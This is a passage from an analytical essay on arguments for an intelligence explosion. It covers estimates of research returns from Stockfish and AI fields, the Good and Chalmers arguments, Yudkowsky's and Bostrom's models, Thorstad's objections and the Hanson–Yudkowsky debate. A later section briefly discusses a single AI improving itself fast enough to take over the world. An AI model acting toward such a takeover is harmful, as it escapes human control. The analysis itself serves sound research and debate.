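| 16 | 12 | 4,100 | 26 |

The earlier date of 19 months, for the same λ and β, assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Here 4.5 months is the doubling time at the initial growth rate, and because growth accelerates immediately, the first doubling takes 3.9 months. Li and colleagues offer their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They also study a version in which improvements arrive at random moments. Its threshold is still r = 1, but it gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

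The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth explodes, but the date of the singularity depends on the difference between them. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is set to 1, the cap in Jones's model, the singularity moves from 16.7 months to 23. If λ is set to 0.5, it moves to 47 months. Historical data often allow a much better estimate of the ratio than of either parameter. If research effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially, many pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit the data equally well. Even a fairly good estimate of r can therefore leave the date very uncertain.

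### Estimates from chess engines and other software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have settled into steady exponential growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this method on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records. They had 255 data points on its playing strength, and converted rating gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. A gain of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes to the program.

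Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the two rates gives r = 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted Jones's equation to the full record, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network. They estimated λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division had therefore overstated r by a factor of almost three. The better estimate is below 1, but the true value could still be above 1. The estimate could also be biased if developers ran more tests when the program looked especially promising.

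If these chess values applied to fully automated AI research, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, software would still become a thousand times as efficient in about five years. A value of r slightly below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion, but not very fast progress.

The data on other kinds of software are much poorer. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it using the data. They started with a 90% probability that r was between 0.03 and 37.5.

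| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

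The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest support. Its doubling time rests on the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law and a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped these solvers at least as much as better hardware. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning are closer to AI research, but they measure training efficiency and the amount of data needed for learning, while the derivation requires the efficiency of running AI systems. Epoch AI gives most weight to the chess result, which has the best data, and does not see strong evidence for a singularity from software alone.

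In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, the systems most likely to do the research. They measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

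Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by OpenAI's resources since late 2022. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. Using one company's resources instead of paper counts therefore moves the central estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

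Forethought combined Epoch AI's estimates with rougher evidence. Across algorithms of all kinds, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 4, but Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution, and it uses the shortcut that went wrong for chess.

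They then adjusted their estimate of r upwards for two omissions. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Most also leave out new capabilities, which might plausibly double r again. Their best guess for r under past conditions was about 1 to 4. The direction of both adjustments is reasonable, but their size is a matter of judgement.

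### Why research effort is hard to measure

Ideas cross between fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research that improved language models. Including every paper on vision would add much irrelevant work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to estimate returns to research on lighting. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they could not construct a series that captured all the relevant research.

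How broadly a field is defined affects the estimate of r because new fields start small. The number of people working on the best chess engines can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs worldwide. A narrow count therefore tends to show fast growth in effort, and so a low r. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding academic research to the figures for AI companies would raise the estimate. They can't check this because nobody knows how much compute academics have used for research over time.

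Long records do not always give precise estimates. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom's data on productivity and research effort in the whole United States economy from 1948 to 2014. The two series rise together so closely that the 67 yearly observations are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. The central estimate of r was 0.25, but the researchers could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity, a conclusion few economists would believe.

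Efficiency is also difficult to measure. An improvement may save a lot of computation in a large model and almost none in a small one, so a single number for "software efficiency" depends on the model size researchers choose. Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. They propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how many improvements each team finds.

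### The case in September 2026

Chan and colleagues combine these strands in the most prominent current statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Eth and Davidson, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the economist Anton Korinek.

They calculate that once automation is complete, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The tenfold acceleration within about 1.5 years, calculated earlier, requires that r stay at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and that nothing else slow progress. After that acceleration, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

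The paper names four frictions:

- Diminishing returns: the effects that λ and β measure.
- Compute and data: researchers need computers for experiments and material for training, and either could run short.
- Tasks that are hard to automate: people might remain necessary for some part of the work.
- Processes that take time: a large training run can last three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result.

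The condition r > 1 covers only diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on compute is mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Their estimate of 1.5 years leaves out the other three frictions and counts from when AI does all the research, not from today.

The paper's calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r and adds no new measurements, so the support of so many prominent researchers does not make the value more certain. The paper does give reasons why the true value could be higher. One is that many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single brilliant one. If so, an increase in capability could be worth more than the same proportional increase in numbers, and effort would grow faster than A.

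### Whether past returns will last

The argument already allows for research getting harder, through β. A stronger objection is that β may rise, so that returns measured in the past no longer apply when AI takes over the research. Some of the gains behind the historical estimates can happen only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Returns must also fall eventually, with r reaching zero at the limit of what any algorithm can do on a given computer.

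Forethought replies that the limit may be far above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. Humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Such AI systems will also probably need far more computation for training than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that much better ways of learning exist. Forethought's later analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumes room for improvement of between 6 and 16 factors of ten. The tenfold acceleration in the worked example requires fewer than three, so it could happen even at the bottom of this range if r held steady until then. However, the range is an assumption, and r could start to fall long before software reached its limit.

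The reply also does not address one form of the objection. All the estimates for AI come from years in which compute was growing quickly. Each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries available, since nobody had yet looked for algorithms that work at that scale. The transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed, so this source of easy discoveries would disappear and r could drop below 1 immediately, however distant the ultimate limits are. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware, including the limits it places on experiments.

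## The argument from machines that design more intelligent machines

Good's 1965 argument is about the intelligence of the AI systems that do the research, and it would apply even if only one machine existed at a time. Better algorithms and cheaper chips, by contrast, can increase the number of these systems without making any of them more intelligent.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's two premises, that an ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of them, make the machine a better designer than any human. They do not yet imply that it can improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), supplies the missing steps:

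1. People designed the first such machine, so it is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design.
2. The machine is a better designer than people are, so it can design something more intelligent than their best.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The second machine is more intelligent than the first and so a better designer, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every later machine.

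The fourth step assumes that intelligence is comparable across machines and that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. An explosion also requires each machine to do what it is capable of doing. Even if all of this holds, the improvements may be too small for an explosion. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on rise forever without reaching 1, and machines could improve in the same way without getting far beyond the first machine.

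Good's argument may not need to start from an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers ultraintelligence sufficient but far more than the argument needs. A machine well below human level overall might still program well enough to improve itself.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers replaced Good's single leap with three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

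1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades of that.
4. AI++ will therefore also arrive within centuries, loosely counted.

Every line of the argument applies only if no "defeater" gets in the way. For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on whether people first build AI with a method that is easy to extend. Having children, for example, produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Chalmers expected machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, to be extendible.

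The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it briefly, suggesting that the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters may be circumstantial, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as a decision to ban the research. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. The definition is deliberately narrow because a conclusion that held "unless something prevents it" would be trivial. A ban on AI research is therefore compatible with the argument, but rapidly diminishing returns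 would refute it.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and other abilities people care about. If the link is weak, programming ability could grow explosively while scientific judgement or wisdom hardly improves.

### How quickly the gains may shrink

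Suppose every machine is at least δ times as intelligent as its designer, where δ is a fixed number above 1. Let I₀ be the intelligence of the human designers and Iₙ that of the nth machine in the series. Then I₁ ≥ δ · I₀, and if Iₙ ≥ δⁿ · I₀, then Iₙ₊₁ ≥ δ · Iₙ ≥ δⁿ⁺¹ · I₀. By induction, Iₙ ≥ δⁿ · I₀ for every n. Since δⁿ grows without bound, so does Iₙ. With δ = 1.1, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the human designers.

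The proof depends on δ staying fixed. If the gain changes from one machine to the next, with g₁ for the first, g₂ for the second and so on, then

Iₙ = I₀ · (1 + g₁)(1 + g₂) … (1 + gₙ)

For positive gains, this product grows without limit exactly when the sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … does. In Chalmers's example of failure, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains add up to 20%, and compounding raises the total to only 21%. If the nth gain is instead 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, …), the sum grows without limit, even though the gains still shrink towards zero.

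| Machine | Gain stays at 10% | Gain is 10% divided by n | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10th | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50th | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.21 |

The middle column would eventually pass any level, but reaching a hundredfold would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ machines. At one machine a second, building them would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe. So the gains must shrink slowly enough to produce superintelligence within a feasible number of generations, which is a stronger requirement than unlimited growth.

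The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can reach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the argument stipulates a minimum size for each improvement, so a shrinking series does not satisfy its premises. This defends the argument's logic, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that improvements of that size will continue. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

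He also repeats a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train still better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Few people would accept this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and a brain can learn only a limited amount. Good's argument has the same form, so it is plausible only if it is supported by facts about AI design that do not hold for teaching.

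### Yudkowsky on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how much a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve that thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron can cause a fission that releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one neutron in the next generation, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. In Chalmers's halving series, each gain leads to half as much gain at the next step, so the equivalent average is 0.5.

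The neutron multiplication factor in Fermi's reactor was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not keep growing without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each generation takes therefore matters as much as the return it produces. An AI that can rewrite its own software may reinvest its gains at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

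Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If the factor is below 1, progress fizzles out, perhaps because each further step in performance needs exponentially more computing. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually as part of the world economy, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. If it is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, a single AI could far surpass humanity, which is the outcome Yudkowsky expects.

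Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the gain in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew. Progress did not slow much either. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the one from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. Yudkowsky concedes that these named fossils do not mark equal steps in intelligence, but he sees no sign of sharply diminishing returns in the wider record.

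Evolution improved brains from outside. Suppose intelligence I rises as Sᵃ, where S is the total selection pressure so far. If a mind then takes over the work of improving itself, and works at a rate proportional to its intelligence, S grows according to

dS/dt = k · Sᵃ

This is the same growth equation, with a in place of p. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as linear or moderately faster than linear over time, but thinks selection for intelligence probably intensified, so the returns to selection may be only linear. Then a equals 1 and growth is exponential, at a rate that can't be determined from the fossils. His case for an explosion would then also need AI designers to be much faster than evolution. They may well be, since a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, while an engineer can apply an improvement immediately.

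*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who interprets the same history differently. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so a few simple changes could have made them much better at all three. In his view, our ancestors improved quickly because evolution had not previously selected for these abilities. AI companies already train and select systems for useful intellectual work, so they may not find similarly easy improvements.

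Humans also owe much of their advantage to language and large populations, which let knowledge accumulate. Yudkowsky accepts that this could be a one-time gain, but doubts that it was the last gain of this kind. For example, AI systems may be able to transfer complete skills to one another, which people cannot do.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same question as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), it is

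rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is resistance to improvement, or the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system does all the work on itself, its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence I. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate of intelligence proportional to I².

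In his numerical example, intelligence was doubling every 18 months before the system contributed much. From then on, it doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if outside researchers keep working and the system starts by contributing as much as they do, which gives dI/dt = k · I(1 + I). Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level about 19 hours before it becomes infinite.

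Bostrom supports the claim that recalcitrance falls by citing the history of computing, in which capacity doubled regularly with what he supposes was roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that effort was far from constant, since doubling the capacity of chips took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But this does not show that recalcitrance rose, because recalcitrance is effort per unit of added capacity, and a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell more than 100,000-fold.

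In Jones's terms, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about 4 times, so dividing one growth rate by the other, as a shortcut, gives an r of about 5. Even if this overstates r almost threefold, as it did for chess, r would still be above 1. Thorstad's other criticism, that doubling the number of transistors need not double intelligence, is more serious because Bostrom's ratio is about intelligence.

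### Many minds and better minds

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer whose owners keep adding computing power. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change. If it is used to add inhabitants, each mind has the same resources as before, and its intelligence stays bounded even with better algorithms. If every mind gets more power, it can think longer about each observation and may decide better, but probably only up to a point, because limited information supports only so much reasoning.

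A larger society might still invent things faster, and Hutter allows that it could count as a more intelligent whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he finds no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part. He also considers an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, which conflicts with later arguments for a software intelligence explosion, though he does not estimate the returns to better algorithms.

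*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. But speed and quality are harder to separate among minds that can do the task at all, since a chess program that searches for longer often finds a better move. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Its individual thoughts might be no deeper than theirs, but for practical purposes it would be far beyond any human.

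Enough beginners can replace one exceptional researcher on some problems but not on others. Suppose each beginner has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem, independently of the others, and anyone can recognise a correct solution. Then 1,000 beginners have a 63% chance of success and 5,000 have a 99% chance. If the solution needs a concept that none of them can form, the chance is zero however many beginners there are. If only an expert can recognise the solution, the beginners may find it and discard it.

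A 1999 chess game came close to a real test of how well people combine their thinking. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team" that chose its moves by majority vote. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took the result as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, but added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably.

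AI researchers would differ from this crowd in two ways. If one system becomes exceptional, its owners can copy it, so they do not have to rely on beginners for long. Identical copies also tend to share blind spots, so their attempts are less independent than those of different people. The equation for a software intelligence explosion includes only total research effort. Setting λ below 1 accounts for duplicated work, but the equation cannot represent a problem that no member of the workforce can solve, so some later models track capability separately from efficiency.

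### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level, but he doubts that machine intelligence will then grow as fast as the argument requires. Many proponents expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Faster scenarios such as Bostrom's therefore need hyperbolic growth that continues until machines are far beyond the human range.

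The meaning of "a thousand times more intelligent" is also unclear. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Chalmers can avoid the multiple by defining AI++ through a comparison with mice, but the proportionality thesis still needs a scale on which gains are proportionate, and he admits that the thesis could fail on a different scale. This objection does not apply to arguments about efficiency, where a thousandfold gain means the same hardware can do a thousand times as much of the same work.

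Thorstad adds two objections to the Turing example. First, the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easiest, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it is evidence about design ability rather than intelligence, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers can answer that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system and for perhaps a hundred steps, but one example does not establish that it holds for that many. Efficiency arguments do not use the proportionality thesis, though their estimates of r also rely on past data and may not hold in the future.

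Besides these points, Thorstad gives five general reasons for doubt.

The first objection is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary the claim seems depends on the comparison, and Yudkowsky notes that people choose different ones: Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses the transitions to farming and industry, and sceptics use failed predictions of a new world. Thorstad can fairly answer that this disagreement isn't positive evidence for the claim. The objection has less force against claims about efficiency, such as a tenfold acceleration of AI research, because they predict much less.

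Good ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. This problem applies fully to efficiency, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and the best reply in that case is that r may still be above 1. Nobody has comparable estimates for intelligence itself.

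Bottlenecks are another obstacle to both kinds of argument. If a process spends a tenth of its time on a step nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Yudkowsky replies that bottlenecks attract investment, and that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time limits them more than equipment does. Neither point removes the limit, although a tenfold speed-up would still be a large acceleration.

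The fourth reason, physical constraints, applies most directly to chips, because transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and heat and factory costs are growing problems. Chalmers answers, much as Forethought did later, that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the highest possible intelligence. Better software can also do more with existing chips, so this objection applies to arguments about software efficiency only because algorithms have ultimate limits and experiments need hardware.

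Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance. One reply is that "linear" depends on the units. Every 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Defenders of an efficiency argument have a stronger reply, because their argument depends on adding research workers, not on making them more intelligent. That reply works only if the workers can already do every part of the research, including the parts that now depend on exceptional people.

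## Which premises the arguments share

If an AI workforce cannot do the hardest parts of research, that is a problem for both the argument from better software and the argument from rising intelligence. These two arguments share other premises, and they have several in common with the arguments from long-run acceleration and faster hardware.

The table compares seven premises. A premise is needed if the argument fails without it, and helpful if it only makes runaway growth faster or more likely. Runaway growth here means an acceleration that carries technology or AI far beyond today's level, not growth to infinity. A fixed input has a supply that stays the same while everything else grows, such as land in Kremer's model. For long-run acceleration, the table shows what it would take for Kremer's loop between people and ideas to start again.

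| Argument | Improvement feeds back into research | Machines replace human researchers | Returns outrun rising difficulty | No fixed input binds | The loop keeps getting faster | The ceiling is far away | The measured quantity tracks useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run acceleration | Needed: better technology has to bring more inventors | Needed: rising income no longer adds people | Needed: but the bar is low | Helpful: growth accelerated even with fixed land | Not needed: most doublings far outlasted a human generation | Needed: technology must have room to improve | Not needed: population and output matter in themselves |
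| Hardware loop | Needed: cheaper chips have to run more researchers | Needed: chips add no human engineers | Needed: each chip generation takes more research | Needed: factories and materials have to keep up | Helpful: slow factories limit the pace | Needed: transistors are nearing the size of atoms | Needed: more compute has to mean more research |
| Software loop | Needed: better AI has to do the next round | Needed: efficiency adds no human staff | Needed: with fixed hardware, r has to exceed 1 | Needed: experiments use a fixed stock of compute | Helpful: long training runs limit the pace | Needed: algorithms have an ultimate limit | Needed: efficiency has to mean more research |
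| Rising intelligence | Needed: each machine has to design the next | Needed: people cannot design beyond their own best | Needed: gains must not shrink too quickly | Helpful: better designers may manage with less | Not needed: Chalmers allows decades per stage | Needed: it must lie far above human intelligence | Needed: intelligence has to mean skill at design |

All four arguments assume that progress feeds back into further progress, that machines can do research, that the returns to research are high enough, and that any ceiling is far off. Someone who extends a historical curve relies on these premises less openly, by assuming that whatever produced the curve will continue.

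The same premise can be much harder to satisfy in one argument than in another. For software on fixed hardware, r has to exceed 1. In Kremer's model, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, so r only has to exceed land's share of output, about a third. Even a third is above the very uncertain central estimate of 0.25 for the United States economy.

The arguments differ just as much in how capable machine researchers must be. Good's argument needs a machine that designs better than the best people. In Kremer's model, inventors are ordinary people who are equally likely to have a useful idea, so large numbers of moderately able machines might restart his loop. The chip production loop needs no machine researchers, because robots can build more factories for existing chips. This loop is also the main exception to the hardware row.

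The rounds of a loop have to keep getting shorter only if the argument predicts a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time if the generation time stays fixed, however quickly the improvements grow, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Growth can still speed up a great deal before this limit matters. In Forethought's rough figures, human population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in year 0, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Only the last two came anywhere near the length of a human generation.

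### Yudkowsky's three schools

People often merge the singularity arguments into a single prediction. Yudkowsky objected to this in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and described three schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil, Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
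| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, and intelligence climbs rapidly until it nears physical limits |

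The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology brings forward the first machines smarter than people, and those machines can speed up technology further. A world with such machines may well be strange in ways that a world with only faster cars and better medicine would not be.

The strong claims tend to conflict. The essay's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, because minds that think at the speed of transistors would make progress much faster than Moore's law predicts. These two claims also conflict with each other, because if the future after superhuman intelligence is completely unpredictable, nobody can know that intelligence will keep rising.

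Small concessions remove most of these conflicts. A forecaster can use a smooth curve to estimate when the first smarter-than-human AI will arrive, without forecasting anything after that. Unpredictability can also be partial. A chess player who cannot foresee a strong program's moves can still be confident that the program will win. Similarly, a person who doesn't know how a superintelligence will become more capable might still predict that it will.

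An intelligence explosion does not require the core claim of accelerating change. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion on whether technological change had been accelerating, because steady progress would eventually produce AI too. Long-run acceleration is therefore only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, and slow economic growth since the 1970s is only weak evidence against one.

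### One project or the whole economy

None of the seven premises determines where the growth would happen. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 and again in the 2011 debate. According to AISafety.info, both expect very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky argued that it would come as a sudden jump when a single AI improves itself, while Hanson argued that it would be more gradual and spread across many projects and industries.

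Hanson doubted that an AI could go from unimportant to powerful enough to take over the world within a week. He guessed that its capability would have to grow by more than twenty factors of ten, which would mean doubling about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that this was too much growth for a week. He imagined that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six factors of ten before it could develop molecular nanotechnology, and grow further after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the rapid phase took two years.

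Hanson expects growth to be widespread mainly because innovation usually consists of many small gains. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that most of these gains come from builders and users, not research laboratories. Large systems with many interacting parts therefore tend to improve smoothly, and the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. To outgrow everyone else combined, a single project would need an unusually large advance, or a rapid series of advances that nobody else could match.

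Much therefore depends on whether progress in AI is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. Citations are an imperfect guide because they show how much other researchers use a paper, not how much it improves a machine's abilities. Hanson also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks far too long, but progress can be fast without being lumpy.

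Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thinks it is mostly content, an enormous stock of knowledge, skills and routines. He compares a mind to New York, whose residents would not move to a desert because someone had built a city there with a better street plan. Yudkowsky gives more weight to architecture, the basic design of the mind. He argues that chimpanzee brains have nearly the same parts as human brains, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science, however much they learn. Hanson answers that humans became powerful by accumulating culture, and that a small group with somewhat better brains, starting again alone in a forest, would still lose to the rest of humanity.

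Modern AI partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models absorb much of humanity's written knowledge in training, so a new project does not have to rediscover it, which removes one of the obstacles Hanson saw to a local explosion. But the leading projects are far larger than the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky had in mind. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are investing a larger share of United States GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A local explosion now seems more likely to begin in a very large company with well-funded rivals.

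Hanson's history suggests the outcome would depend on how easily those rivals could copy the leader. Early humans displaced their competitors almost completely, because the competitors could neither adopt their abilities nor trade with them. Farming spread partly because farmers took over new land and partly because their neighbours copied them. Edinburgh was among the first places to benefit from the Industrial Revolution, but it relied on a wider economy and never dominated the world.

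How widely the gains spread may also depend on which loop is running. A software loop can stay inside the data centres of one company, which can keep its discoveries secret. A chip loop involves chip designers, factories, equipment makers and power suppliers, and each can demand a share of the gains. Hanson's picture therefore fits the hardware loops better, while Yudkowsky's is more plausible for software.

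A person can expect an intelligence explosion without expecting one project to take the lead. AISafety.info reports that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a continuous approach to it. Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary human research might produce large enough leaps in AI before self-improvement begins to matter. If so, one project could gain a sudden lead without the feedback that the singularity arguments describe.

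### Which arguments survive a failed premise

If chip technology stops improving, Solomonoff's loop between machine researchers and cheaper computers stops too, and Kurzweil's law fails unless a new kind of hardware takes over. The chip production loop can continue because robots can keep making the existing chips. Kremer's loop can also restart if the economy can afford enough of those chips to run machine inventors.

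The software argument also holds, because it assumes fixed hardware. Its evidence would be weaker if the total stock of compute stopped growing too, since the estimates of r for AI come from years when compute grew quickly. The argument from rising intelligence holds only if existing chips can run much more intelligent machines, which Hutter doubted.

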